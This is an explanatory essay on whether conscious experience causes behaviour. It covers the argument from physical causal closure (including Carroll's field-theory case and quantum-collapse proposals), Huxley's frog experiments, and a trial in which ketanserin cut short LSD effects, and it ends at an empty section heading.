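# Does consciousness explain anything we do? The argument from physics and from drugs

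## The argument and the terms it uses

Epiphenomenalism is the view that events in the brain cause experiences and that experiences cause nothing physical. Few philosophers of mind hold it, and many take care to avoid it. People are drawn to it because physical science seems able to account for everything a human body does, and because drugs and injuries change what people feel by changing their brains.

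Suppose someone's head aches, she takes a tablet, and half an hour later the ache has gone. Asked why she took it, she says that her head hurt. A physiologist could explain the action without mentioning the pain. Nerve signals reach the brain, activity there sends new signals down to the arm, muscles contract, and the hand closes on the tablet. The drug then alters the body's chemistry, the brain activity changes, and the ache fades. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, gives a similar account of someone moving an arm out of a painful position, and adds that it is very rough. But if a physiologist could fill in every detail, what would the ache itself explain? It came and went with certain brain processes, and physical causes were apparently enough to move the hand.

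In *Epiphenomenalism Explained* (2010), Bacrac defends the view using the example of going to the dentist with a toothache. He thinks the word "toothache" labels a group of neural processes that both produce the ache and cause the patient to go to the dentist. People will keep saying "because I have toothache", just as they keep saying that the sun rose.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind this goes as follows.

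1. Every bodily movement, speech included, has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Changing the brain changes experience.
3. So experience depends on the brain and adds nothing to the explanation of behaviour.

A sufficient cause is enough to bring about an event without help from anything else. Step 1 applies causal closure to the human body. Causal closure is the wider thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The words "that has a cause" allow for the possibility that some quantum events happen by pure chance. "Behaviour" covers any bodily movement, including talking and writing about one's own experience. Step 1 therefore covers the woman's remark that her head hurt as well as her reaching for the tablet, and this is where many people begin to find the argument hard to accept.

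Step 2 rests on familiar facts about anaesthetics, antidepressants, LSD, brain surgery and head injuries. Philosophers often state a stronger version of this step, called supervenience, which says that experience never changes unless the brain changes too. The brain can change without experience changing, since much brain activity makes no difference to how anything feels. The neural basis of an experience is the brain process that occurs whenever that experience occurs. This definition leaves open how the two are related, as it must, because the argument depends on that relation.

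Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. Step 2 implies that experience depends on the brain, but concluding that experience adds nothing to the explanation of behaviour requires two further premises, which usually go unstated.

The argument assumes that experience is distinct from its neural basis. If the ache is instead identical to the brain process that moved the hand, then the ache moved the hand, and no separate experience is left without effects. Similarly, raising the temperature of butter melts it, even though raising its temperature is the same thing as making its particles move more energetically. Bacrac rejects this comparison. He says physicists can prove that temperature is identical to particle motion in a gas, but nobody has any means of proving that experience is identical to neural events.

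The other missing premise is that behaviour does not regularly have two sufficient causes at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives Caesar's death as a single event that did, since more than one of the stab wounds would probably have killed him on its own. If a brain process and an experience were each sufficient for every human action, the ache would be a real cause of the reaching, although the hand would have moved without it.

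Both premises are open to challenge, but together with causal closure they imply that experiences do not cause behaviour. A surprisingly small change to the argument leads to a quite different conclusion. Mørch sets out the standard argument for physicalism, the view that experience is nothing over and above physical processes. That argument also starts from causal closure and rules out regular double causation, but its remaining premise is that experiences do affect behaviour, and it concludes that they must be physical. In effect, four claims cannot all be true: causal closure, the distinctness of experience, the absence of regular double causation, and the everyday belief that pain makes people do things. Epiphenomenalists give up the everyday belief, while physicalists give up distinctness.

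Much therefore depends on whether experience is distinct from its neural basis, and steps 1 and 2 do not include that claim. Physicalists argue that the evidence from drugs and injuries supports their own view, because the simplest explanation of why experience changes with the brain is that the two are one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the argument from sufficient physical causes does not support dualism. It is an argument for epiphenomenalism addressed to people who are already dualists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* describes the view as a last resort, which people adopt because every alternative looks worse to them.

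### What "experience" means

An experience here means what it is like for someone to feel, see or think something. The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), and many writers call the same thing "phenomenal consciousness". *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) gives the examples of seeing a vivid green, feeling a sharp pain, feeling a deep regret and thinking that one is late. Two of the other uses of the word "consciousness" cause trouble.

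Doctors use the word "consciousness" partly to mean wakefulness. But people have experiences while asleep, because they dream, and *Bridging dream and wake states* (2026) treats dreaming in REM sleep as a form of consciousness in its own right. People may also be awake without having experiences. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, once called the vegetative state, open their eyes, yawn and go through cycles of sleep and waking while showing no awareness of their surroundings. Bedside examination is a poor guide to whether they have experiences. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, reports that up to one in four patients with this diagnosis may produce deliberate brain activity on command, for instance when a doctor asks them to imagine playing tennis. Brain scans also miss some conscious patients. One patient with a severe brain injury showed no response to commands in the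 scanner, but after recovering said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

The harder distinction is between experience and the availability of information. Block (1994), in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, introduced the term "access-consciousness" for the latter. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, quotes the definition, which says that a state is access-conscious if having it puts a representation of its content in position to serve as a premise in reasoning and to rationally control action and speech. This defines access-consciousness by what a state can do, so nobody could sensibly hold that access-consciousness does nothing.

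Block's main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter flashes a line there and asks them to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. But they cannot use the information unprompted. In a common illustration, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Several writers concluded that consciousness must have the function of making information usable. Block replied that these patients lack both experience and access in the blind area, and that the missing ability is plainly a function of access. Crediting it to experience instead requires an argument, which these writers did not give. Anyone who answers the epiphenomenalist by pointing out how useful consciousness is risks the same mistake.

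### Three claims that people run together

"Consciousness does nothing" can mean at least three things.

The claim that consciousness explains nothing we do can mean that experience causes nothing physical, which is epiphenomenalism. It can also mean that mental events do cause things, but only by virtue of their physical properties, a subtler view that can trouble physicalists as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two worries with the example of a soprano who sings the word "freedom" on a high note and shatters a window. Her singing broke the glass by its pitch and loudness, and the meaning of the word played no part. On the second view, what a pain feels like likewise plays no part in moving the hand, even though the pain itself does move it.

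A second claim is that experience explains nothing. A factor has explanatory power if citing it helps someone understand or predict why something happened, and it is not obvious that only causes can do this. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it helps a sailor predict one. If experiences are reliable signs of the brain processes that cause behavior, citing them might help in a similar way. The premises of the argument are about causes, while step 3 is about explanation, so the argument needs to justify moving from one to the other.

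The last claim is that experience does not exist. An epiphenomenalist, who thinks that brains produce experiences, cannot accept this. In a single sentence, Bacrac grants the "total impotence" of consciousness and proclaims its "supreme importance".

### How the main positions respond

Physicalists accept steps 1 and 2 and deny that experience is something distinct. In the version called identity theory, an experience is the same thing as its neural basis and therefore has all the same effects.

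Property dualists hold that brains have experiential properties that are not physical. This supplies the argument's missing premise of distinctness, so a property dualist who also accepts causal closure and rules out regular double causation is therefore an epiphenomenalist. Bacrac objects to the label "dualism" because he does not believe in two things that could exist independently. But he believes that matter has a conscious attribute as well as a physical one, which is property dualism as most writers use the term.

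Interactionists reject step 1. They agree that the brain affects experience, and they hold that experience is non-physical and also affects the brain. On their view, a purely physical account of the moving hand would leave out one of its causes. Descartes thought this interaction took place in the pineal gland.

Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, accept steps 1 and 2 but reject the conclusion. They say that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, and that matter in itself is experience or something that makes up experience. If so, the physical causes of behaviour already contain experience or its ingredients.

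Illusionists also accept both steps, but they deny that this leaves an experience that has no effects, because they hold that experience as philosophers describe it only seems to exist. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, notes that some critics take this for a denial of consciousness altogether. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, he thinks conscious states are real functional states of the brain, which help control behaviour, and that people are mistaken about their nature.

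A few dualists accept regular double causation, which lets them keep both closure and a mind that has effects. Chalmers lists their view as an option but thinks it may be hard to believe.

### Huxley's automata

The best-known early statement of epiphenomenalism is a lecture by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. Doctors used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it, and William James seems to have introduced "epiphenomenalism" later, in 1890. James opposed the view, partly because feelings fit so well with what is good or bad for the body.

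Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, began with people whose spinal cords are severed. They cannot feel their legs or move them at will, but their legs still draw up if someone tickles their soles. Huxley inferred that the cord below the injury works without consciousness, in frogs as in people. Yet when he put acetic acid on a frog's skin below such a cut, the frog wiped it off with the nearer foot, and if he held that foot, it eventually used the other one. A frog without the front division of its brain could do much more. It swam when thrown into water. When the hand it sat on slowly turned over, it climbed across the edge and settled on the back of the hand. It also jumped around a book standing between it and the light, although it otherwise appeared blind.

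His human case was a French sergeant, F., whose skull had been fractured by a bullet in the war of 1870. Once or twice a month F. fell into a state that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. He walked, smoked, dressed and went to bed at the usual time, but pins and strong electric shocks produced no sign of pain, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he wrote a letter to his general while his physician, Mesnet, kept pulling away the top sheet of paper. Each time, F. carried on writing on the sheet below. At the end he read over the last page, which was blank except for his signature, and made corrections where the words would have been.

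Huxley concluded from this that the consciousness of animals has no more influence on their bodies than a steam whistle has on the engine of a locomotive. He then extended the conclusion to people. He said that the feeling of willing something is a symbol of the brain state that causes the act, and does not cause the act. He pointed to injuries, stimulants and narcotics to show that thought and emotion depend on the brain, so the argument from drugs is at least as old as his lecture.

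He admitted that nobody could obtain direct evidence about whether F. was conscious during the attacks. He also conceded that nobody could logically refute a person who insisted that the severed part of a spinal cord had its own consciousness, with no way of making itself known.

Even if the frogs and the sergeant felt nothing at all, their behaviour would not show that experience has no effect in an intact animal. Huxley wrote that the frog gets about quite as well without consciousness as with it, but by his own description the frog without its forebrain never moves unless something disturbs it, and would starve before it fed itself. The operation removes brain tissue and (presumably) experience together, so it cannot show which loss changed the frog's behaviour. The abilities that survive might still depend on experience in an intact animal. Block makes a related point with a computer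 that runs on water. An electrical machine might do the same calculations without any water, but it would be wrong to conclude that the water in the first machine does nothing.

Huxley claimed only that he saw no evidence of consciousness moving matter, in animals or in people, which is weaker than step 1. Frogs that swim without a forebrain make it easier to believe that every human movement has a sufficient physical cause, but the case for this has to come from physics and from what physiologists have found in working nerves and muscles.

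## Whether physics accounts for everything people do

The first step of the argument is that every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause. On this view physics fixes behaviour, so the complete physical state of a person and her surroundings, together with the laws of physics, determines what she will do next, or at least how likely each movement is if some quantum events happen by chance. A weaker claim is that behaviour is consistent with physics, meaning that nobody ever does anything that breaks a physical law. A stronger claim is that physics explains behaviour, so that someone who knew all the physics would understand why a person acted as she did.

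The epiphenomenalist's argument needs physics to fix behaviour, not just to be consistent with it. Every move in a game of chess is consistent with the rules, but the rules do not determine which move is made. If physics similarly left a brain several possible outcomes, a non-physical experience could select among them without breaking any law. The philosopher David Papineau, who has defended causal closure at length, has worded it in two ways, as *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* records. In one, physical effects have sufficient physical causes. In the other, they have physical causes that fix their chances, which suits a world with quantum chance. Talk of "fixing" also relies less on the word "cause", which physical theories do not define, as Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*.

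Nobody has derived a human action from particle physics. A brain contains roughly 10²⁷ particles, and nobody could write down their state, let alone calculate what they will do. The evidence that physics fixes behaviour is therefore indirect. Physicists test the laws on systems simple enough to calculate, then argue that the same laws hold in the brain. Fixing behaviour is also different from explaining it. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) gives the most detailed modern case that physics leaves no gaps in everyday life, but he also says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels. He adds that understanding particles does not help much with psychology or economics.

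### Energy and nerves

For a long time physics did not forbid a soul from moving a body. Descartes thought that the total amount of motion in the world stays constant, but his measure ignored direction, so a mind could steer a particle without adding motion. Leibniz objected that the correct law takes direction into account. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, whether conservation laws rule out non-physical causes depends on which conservation laws one has. Newton's physics again left room for a mind to move a body, because it set no real limit on what kinds of force there might be, including mental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the modern, stricter view to the discovery of energy conservation in the mid-nineteenth century and to twentieth-century physiology.

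A decision to move would violate conservation of energy if it gave the brain energy from nowhere. This limits how a non-physical mind could act, but it doesn't establish causal closure. In *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, Gibb argues that the conservation laws do not establish closure even if non-physical energy does not exist. The inference also needs premises about how causes work, for instance that a non-physical thing could affect a body only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in it or by redistributing it. A mind that affected the body in some other way would not violate the conservation laws.

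Physiologists meanwhile traced movement back from muscle to nerve to brain and found ordinary chemistry and electricity at each stage. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley (a grandson of the Huxley who experimented on frogs) published equations that reproduce the shape and approximate speed of a nerve impulse from the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane. The equations contain no mental force. According to the blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), Papineau thinks the evidence for closure became overwhelming only around this time, and that this is why physicalism then displaced its rivals in philosophy. Neuroscientists now mostly take closure for granted. *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, for example, treats the claim that neural activity is fully embedded in the brain's physical causal structure as current knowledge.

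Still, the evidence is mostly that nobody has found a deviation from known physics. Hodgkin and Huxley studied a squid nerve fibre, where an interactionist would not expect experience to have an effect, and a very small deviation in a living human brain could have gone unnoticed.

### Carroll's argument

Carroll's case starts from quantum field theory and does not rely on examining brains. In this theory, the basic ingredients of the world are fields, which have a value at every point in space. Particles are small packets of energy in these fields. An electron, for instance, is a packet of energy in the electron field.

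An effective field theory is a quantum field theory that physicists apply only to interactions below some chosen energy, called the cutoff. They do not need to know what happens above it. Perhaps there are heavy particles up there that nobody has found, or perhaps space itself breaks up into discrete pieces. Whatever the truth, its influence on low-energy events comes down to the values of a few numbers that experimenters can measure, such as masses and charges, plus an endless series of small corrections. For a single field φ with cutoff Λ, Carroll writes the potential energy as

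½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the field's mass and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be neither enormous nor tiny. Λ appears in the denominator of the φ⁵ term and every term after it. At an energy E far below the cutoff Λ, the effect of the φ⁵ term is reduced by a factor of about E/Λ, and that of the next term by about (E/Λ)².

The theory therefore has a built-in range of validity, which older theories lacked. Newton's law of gravity worked well for the planets, but nothing in it indicated whether it would fail for strong gravity, very weak gravity or fast-moving objects, so physicists had to look to find out. An effective field theory should hold for any interaction below its cutoff, even where nobody has tested it, as long as its basic assumptions are right. These are quantum mechanics, relativity and locality. Locality means that a field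 at one point responds directly only to what is happening at that point.

Carroll first argues that the world at low energies should look like an effective field theory, whatever the deeper theory is. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that this follows from the basic assumptions, though he called the result a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Carroll then argues that physicists already have the right theory for everyday conditions, which he calls the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak, which in practice means anywhere not close to a black hole or something similarly extreme.

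Brain chemistry involves energies far below those at which physicists have tested the Core Theory. The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at about 10¹³ electron volts, but many smaller particles share that energy, so Carroll estimates that experimenters have thoroughly tested the theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* puts the electrochemical reactions inside living things below 10². Pulling an electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electron volts, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6. Only the energy per particle matters, so the size of the brain makes no difference. For the Core Theory to fail in brain chemistry on grounds of energy, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion. The first of the small corrections also shrinks by about that factor.

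That leaves the possibility of something physicists have not discovered. If an unknown particle X influences the electrons in a brain, then an electron and an X must be able to interact. Quantum field theory ties the likelihood of this interaction to the likelihood that an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, will annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists call this link crossing symmetry, and it means that a collider with enough energy can make any particle that influences electrons.

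Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collided electrons and positrons to produce Z bosons, which are heavy, short-lived particles. They would have noticed even an invisible X, because it would have given the Z boson an extra way to decay. They expressed the measured decay rate as a number of neutrino types and got 2.984 ± 0.008, close to the three known types. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle below about 4×10¹⁰ electron volts interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. Colliders might have missed a heavier particle, but astronomers' estimates of the unseen matter in the Solar System limit how many there could be. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts, there could be at most about three per litre.

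An undiscovered field might instead be like gravity, with particles that are too feeble to detect individually but add up to a noticeable force. Experimenters have looked for this by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. Any new force that reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, smaller than a typical human cell, a force a billion times stronger than gravity could have gone unnoticed. That force would still be 10²⁷ times weaker than electromagnetism, which governs the brain's chemistry.

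Some philosophers suggest that familiar particles have mental properties as well as physical ones. Carroll asks what would happen if an electron could be "happy" or "sad" the way its spin can be up or down. To predict how often electrons scatter off one another, physicists add up contributions from every state an electron can be in. They count two spin states for the electron and two for the positron, and the predictions match what colliders record. If electrons also had two moods, the scattering rates would be visibly different. All electrons might be in the same mood, which would not change the count, but then the mood would not affect anything an electron does. Alternatively, mental states might not enter the sum the way physical states do. Carroll cannot refute this suggestion, and objects only that it leaves unclear what mental states are supposed to be like.

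He makes a related point about mental properties that depend entirely on physical ones. If a brain state always leads to a certain experience, and that experience always leads to a certain movement, then a theory that links the brain state directly to the movement makes the same predictions as one that includes the experience.

### How far the argument reaches

Carroll's argument is not a proof, and he names its loopholes. One is that forces might depend on the overall arrangement of particles, so that particles arranged as a brain would produce a force that the same particles arranged as a cantaloupe would not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully. The more important loophole here is that the argument assumes from the start that the world is physical, and he says that otherwise "all bets are off". Interactionists deny this assumption, so the argument cannot refute them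 by itself.

Hands move because ions cross membranes and molecules change shape, and the Core Theory includes an equation for how the particles involved behave. To move a hand, a non-physical experience would have to make particles do something the equation does not predict, or do something more or less often than it predicts. This would have to happen at energies where the equation agrees with every known experiment. But nobody has tested the equation in a working brain with anything like the precision of a collider experiment. Carroll grants that laws which apply only to complicated collections of particles are "not necessarily ruled out", because colliders examine a few particles at a time.

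The evidence that behaviour is consistent with physics is about as good as evidence gets. The claim that physics fixes behaviour is an extrapolation from it, but a strong one, because it would be false only if there were a new law of nature. (Johannes Kleiner and Stephan Hartmann object to closure for a different reason, that it would make theories of consciousness impossible to test.) Several people have tried to say what the new law might be, or where the extrapolation fails.

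### Tilting quantum chances

A mind could most obviously intervene where physics does not determine the outcome. Quantum theory assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude, written ψ. Under the Born rule, the probability of result a is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, p(a) = |ψₐ|². As far as anyone knows, which result occurs is random apart from these probabilities.

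The Nobel-winning neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a non-physical mind acts on the brain at the synapse, where one nerve cell signals to another by releasing small packets of neurotransmitter. Whether a packet is released at any moment is a matter of probability. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe his proposal in *From Maps to Metabolism*, the mind adds no energy and selects among outcomes that physics already allows. In a later version, which Eccles developed with the physicist Friedrich Beck, mental units called "psychons" change the probability of release. Each psychon is paired with a bundle of about a hundred neurons in the cortex.

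If intentions changed what people do by influencing quantum events in the brain, this would conflict with physics. Quantum theory gives probabilities for combinations of events as well as for single ones, including the combination in which thousands of synapses release together and an arm goes up. If people's intentions make arms go up more often than those probabilities allow, the theory is wrong about brains. But wanting to raise an arm has not made it any more likely to rise if the frequencies match the predictions exactly.

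Carroll writes the general form of such a proposal as p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), which would replace the Born rule. Here M stands for some mental aspect of the situation and f for an unknown function. The new rule could speed up or slow down reactions in a brain without showing up in experiments on unconscious equipment, which is what physicists have used. The ordinary Born rule has passed its tests, including one on a single spin in a solid, but there seems to have been no comparable test on living brain tissue. An experimenter would have to know the amplitudes in the tissue before she could say that the frequencies were off. Carroll replies that this would be a "wild modification" of physics rather than a loophole in it. Anyone who proposes it needs to say what M is, how M changes over time and what f is.

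In *Irruption Theory* (2023), the cognitive scientist Tom Froese uses the same gap to make a prediction. He starts from three axioms: people's motivations, as such, make a difference to their bodies; nobody can measure how they do so; and the material body does not fully determine behaviour. He proposes that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. Brain activity should therefore become less predictable, or higher in entropy, when someone is more involved in what she is doing. He thinks the effects must begin on a very small scale, since otherwise somebody would have noticed them, and that the body amplifies them until they can affect behaviour.

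Neural entropy falls in dreamless sleep and rises under psychedelics, and random fluctuations in brain activity increase just as someone starts a spontaneous movement. Froese takes all of this as evidence for his view. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* applies the same axioms to people whose brain activity falls out of step while they interact.

The entropy of a recording measures how surprising the signal is given earlier recordings, not how surprising it would be to someone who knew the position of every ion. A deterministic process can produce a signal that looks random, as the random-number generators in ordinary computers do. *Irruption and Absorption* claims that a desire shows up as bodily changes that nobody could derive from all the earlier material causes, even in principle. Scalp electrodes are nowhere near able to show that, and most physicalists would expect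 more neural entropy during waking life anyway, because a waking brain is doing more.

Carroll's papers predate irruption theory, but his reply to changes in the Born rule also applies to it. Unpredictability beyond what quantum theory already allows changes the probabilities, and Froese would need to supply the new rule. The theory also gives motives an odd role. The woman's wish to be rid of her headache would disturb her brain slightly, and the physical organisation of her body would turn that disturbance into a sensible movement towards the tablets.

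### Consciousness and collapse

A different proposal concerns when quantum chance operates. The wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum system, can combine several positions of a particle at once, which physicists call a superposition, but measuring the position gives a single answer. According to textbooks, the wave function "collapses" when a measurement takes place, but there is no textbook definition of measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse.

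Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, build a model in which consciousness collapses the wave function, though they do not endorse the idea and both have considerable sympathy for rival interpretations. They point out that the usual objections are circular. Physicists dismiss the idea because it leads to dualism, and philosophers dismiss dualism because it conflicts with the causal closure of physics. But collapse is one place where physics may not be closed, so the two objections cannot support each other.

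The simplest version of the idea, in which conscious states can never be in superposition, fails for another reason. Quantum states evolve smoothly, so they have to pass through superpositions of two definite states to get from one to the other. A property that cannot enter a superposition can therefore never change. This is the quantum Zeno effect, in which continuous measurement freezes a system. If consciousness were such a property, a person who was asleep and unconscious could never wake up.

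Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow conscious states to enter superpositions, but make these superpositions unstable. They use integrated information theory to specify which ones collapse. The theory assigns a physical system an amount of consciousness, Φ, and a structure, its Q-shape, that represents the kind of experience it has. In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, Okon and Sebastián (2018) worked with a version in which differences in Φ trigger the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen object that a person looking at a screen in a superposition of green and blue may have the same amount of consciousness whichever color she sees. Nothing would then collapse, and she would remain in a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. They make collapse depend on the Q-shape instead.

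The model predicts that an isolated system with the right structure will lose interference, the effect physicists use to detect superpositions. Experimenters have found interference in molecules of around 2,000 atoms, so if collapse is fast, systems that simple do not trigger it. The theory assigns consciousness even to some pairs of units that keep swapping states, and a quantum computer could put such a pair in superposition. Chalmers and McQueen expect this test to count against the simple form of their model. Physicists built a related device in 2016 that showed a superposition, but its parts do not feed back into one another, so it probably has no Φ and does not refute the model. Collapse should also release a little heat. Physicists have considered looking for similar spontaneous warming, though not from consciousness, in a German cave that stays at 9 °C all year. The most telling experiment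 would place an isolated human being in a superposition of conscious states and look for interference, but it may never be possible.

Carroll largely sets aside the idea that consciousness causes collapse. He points out that several worked-out accounts of measurement, including the many-worlds interpretation, give consciousness no special role. He also compares collapse in the dualist version to Descartes's pineal gland. Chalmers and McQueen fairly reply that if the existence of alternatives were a reason to reject an interpretation, people would have to reject every interpretation.

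Even if the model is right, it gives experience a limited role. Consciousness triggers the collapse, but the Born rule still sets the odds of each result. The ache would help make it definite whether the woman's hand moves, but how it feels would not make her more likely to reach for the tablets. A physicalist could also keep all the mathematics and say that the physical Q-shape causes the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen discuss this objection and answer that a dualist can posit a basic law that the experience itself resists superposition. That law would give experience an effect, but no experiment could distinguish it from the physicalist's.

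### Complexity and levels

Strong emergence is the view that a sufficiently complex system behaves in ways that nobody could derive, even in principle, from the behaviour of its parts. In a brain, electrons would follow different rules from electrons in a rock. Carroll sketches how the masses and charges of particles might change with their situation, perhaps according to how much integrated information surrounds them. The rates of chemical reactions would then change. Adrian Kent, also a physicist, argues for new laws connecting experience and matter because feelings fit so well with what is good and bad for the body.

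Chemists could in principle measure such a change, but no experiment of the required kind appears to exist, as Carroll acknowledges. He objects that if a particle's mass or charge varied, energy and momentum would not be conserved unless some "mental sector" made up the difference. Locality would also fail, because an electron would need to respond to how matter is organised centimetres away. Bacteria can respond to how crowded their surroundings are, but they detect it with internal machinery that electrons lack. A brain is also not an extreme environment. Carroll divides its volume into cubes with sides equal to the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics, and finds fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. By these standards a brain is practically empty space, so there is no physical reason to expect the laws to change there, and the only reason to expect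 it comes from consciousness itself.

In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), the mathematician George Ellis objects to closure without appealing to consciousness. He denies that particle physics is causally complete by itself in solids, computers or living things. In a computer, the algorithm determines which way the currents flow. In an organism, conditions at higher levels constrain what molecules do, and the constraints change from moment to moment. His technical argument is that the basic laws have symmetries that larger structures lack. The laws treat all directions in space alike, while a crystal's structure differs from one direction to another. He argues that physicists cannot derive the crystal from the symmetric laws alone, so they have to add facts about the larger structure. He concludes that only the lower and higher levels together form a closed system.

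Ellis does not predict that an electron will ever violate the equation that governs it locally, so there is no new force to look for. His argument from symmetry is also weaker than it sounds, because laws that favour no direction can still produce a lopsided result from a lopsided starting point. Carroll's claim is about the laws together with the complete quantum state, which already includes the shape of the crystal and the program in the computer's memory. The Core Theory itself contains a broken symmetry, which gives particles such as the electron their mass. Carroll accepts that influence from the whole to the parts may be a useful idea in biology, where the parts are themselves complicated, but he objects to applying it to elementary particles.

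A physicalist already believes in everything on Ellis's higher levels, from cells to societies. If Ellis is right, causal closure holds for the physical world as a whole but not for its bottom level alone, and an epiphenomenalist can accept that.

Ellis does have a strong case about explanation. Someone who wants to know why a computer printed 7 learns very little from a complete history of its electrons, even if the history is accurate in every detail and the electrons did nothing unusual. They learn much more from hearing that the program adds 3 and 4. Similarly, a record of every ion that moved while the woman reached for her tablets would be just as accurate, but most people would still want to ask her why she took them.

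## What drugs do to experience, and what that shows about the brain

The tablets also illustrate the argument's other premise, that changing the brain changes experience, but psychedelics and anaesthetics are better test cases. These drugs act on the brain directly, and pharmacologists know many of the molecules they attach to. Ibuprofen, by contrast, works largely by stopping irritated tissue from making the chemicals that sensitise nerve endings, so much of its effect comes before any signal reaches the brain.

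Dualists, like nearly everyone else, accept that drugs alter experience, but people disagree about what follows from that. The answer depends partly on how closely changes in experience match changes in the brain, and partly on whether drugs alter only what comes in through the senses or also how people think and who they feel they are.

### Stopping an LSD trip

A receptor is a protein that changes what a cell does when the right molecule attaches to it. LSD attaches to several kinds of receptor for serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal, and to receptors for dopamine, adrenaline and histamine. Because LSD has so many targets, its effect on experience doesn't show which of them is responsible. One way to find out is to block one kind of receptor and ask people whether the trip stops.

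*Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD* (Becker, Klaiber and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Basel that did roughly this. The researchers used ketanserin, a blood-pressure medicine that occupies the serotonin 2A receptor without activating it. Twenty-four healthy volunteers each attended two 14-hour sessions at least ten days apart. In each session they took 100 micrograms of LSD and, an hour later, capsules containing either 40 milligrams of ketanserin or a placebo. Each volunteer received ketanserin in one session and the placebo in the other, in random order, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which. For the rest of the day the volunteers rated the strength of the effects from 0 to 100.

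The effect lasted an average of 8.5 hours with the placebo and 3.5 hours with ketanserin. At one in the afternoon, the average rating was 80 on the placebo day and 9 on the ketanserin day.

The amount of LSD in the blood was practically the same on both days. It peaked at about 2.1 nanograms per millilitre with the placebo and 2.2 with ketanserin, and its half-life was about four hours with both. So ketanserin did not work by clearing LSD out of the body. It did not simply make people too drowsy to notice the effects either, because they rated themselves less tired overall on ketanserin. At one o'clock there was still plenty of LSD in their blood, but it was no longer producing a trip. Becker and colleagues estimate that enough ketanserin reached the brain to push nearly all the LSD off the 2A receptors. LSD apparently kept some of its other effects, since blood levels of BDNF, a protein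 that helps nerve cells grow, rose just as much on both days.

Ketanserin did not significantly lower the peak of the experience, which averaged 89 with it and 93 without. The peak came about two hours after the LSD, probably before ketanserin had taken full effect. The total score on a questionnaire about mystical experiences did not change significantly either, and the researchers suspect that this score mainly reflects the peak. Ketanserin did lower two of the more specific peak ratings, from 81 to 67 for the feeling of losing one's self and from 86 to 78 for visual changes. The researchers did not correct for testing so many outcomes, so these smaller differences deserve some caution, but the difference in duration is far too large for the lack of correction to matter.

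Participants took LSD in every session and knew they were taking it. Anyone whose trip faded early could presumably guess which capsules they had swallowed. Expectation can change how people feel, but its effect would have to be remarkably large to lower a score from 80 to 9. The review *Trip killers* calls the trial the clearest demonstration in humans that a drug can reverse a psychedelic experience already underway.

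The trial alone does not show that the 2A receptor is responsible, because ketanserin also blocks an adrenaline receptor and a histamine receptor that LSD binds to. The case for 2A rests on similarities among psychedelics. *Molecular and Functional Imaging Studies of Psychedelic Drug Action* (Cumming, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes synthetic hallucinogens that bind to 2A receptors about ten times more strongly than to the closely related 2C receptor, and about a thousand times more strongly than to the 1A receptor. In *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, ketanserin also strongly reduced the effects of mescaline, the drug in the peyote cactus, in 16 volunteers. Brain scans reviewed in *PET in neurotherapeutic discovery and development* (Chassé and Vasdev, 2024) confirm that ketanserin occupies 2A receptors in living people, and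 more of them at higher doses. According to *Animal models in psychedelic research*, nobody has reported comparable measurements for LSD in any species, so the claim that ketanserin displaced LSD in Basel is still an inference.

Activating the 2A receptor is not enough to cause hallucinations. Cumming and colleagues point out that lisuride, a chemical relative of LSD, activates the receptor without causing them. This may be because the receptor can start different chains of reactions inside a cell, depending on what attaches to it. The neural basis of a trip must include some of what happens after the drug attaches.

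### From dose to experience

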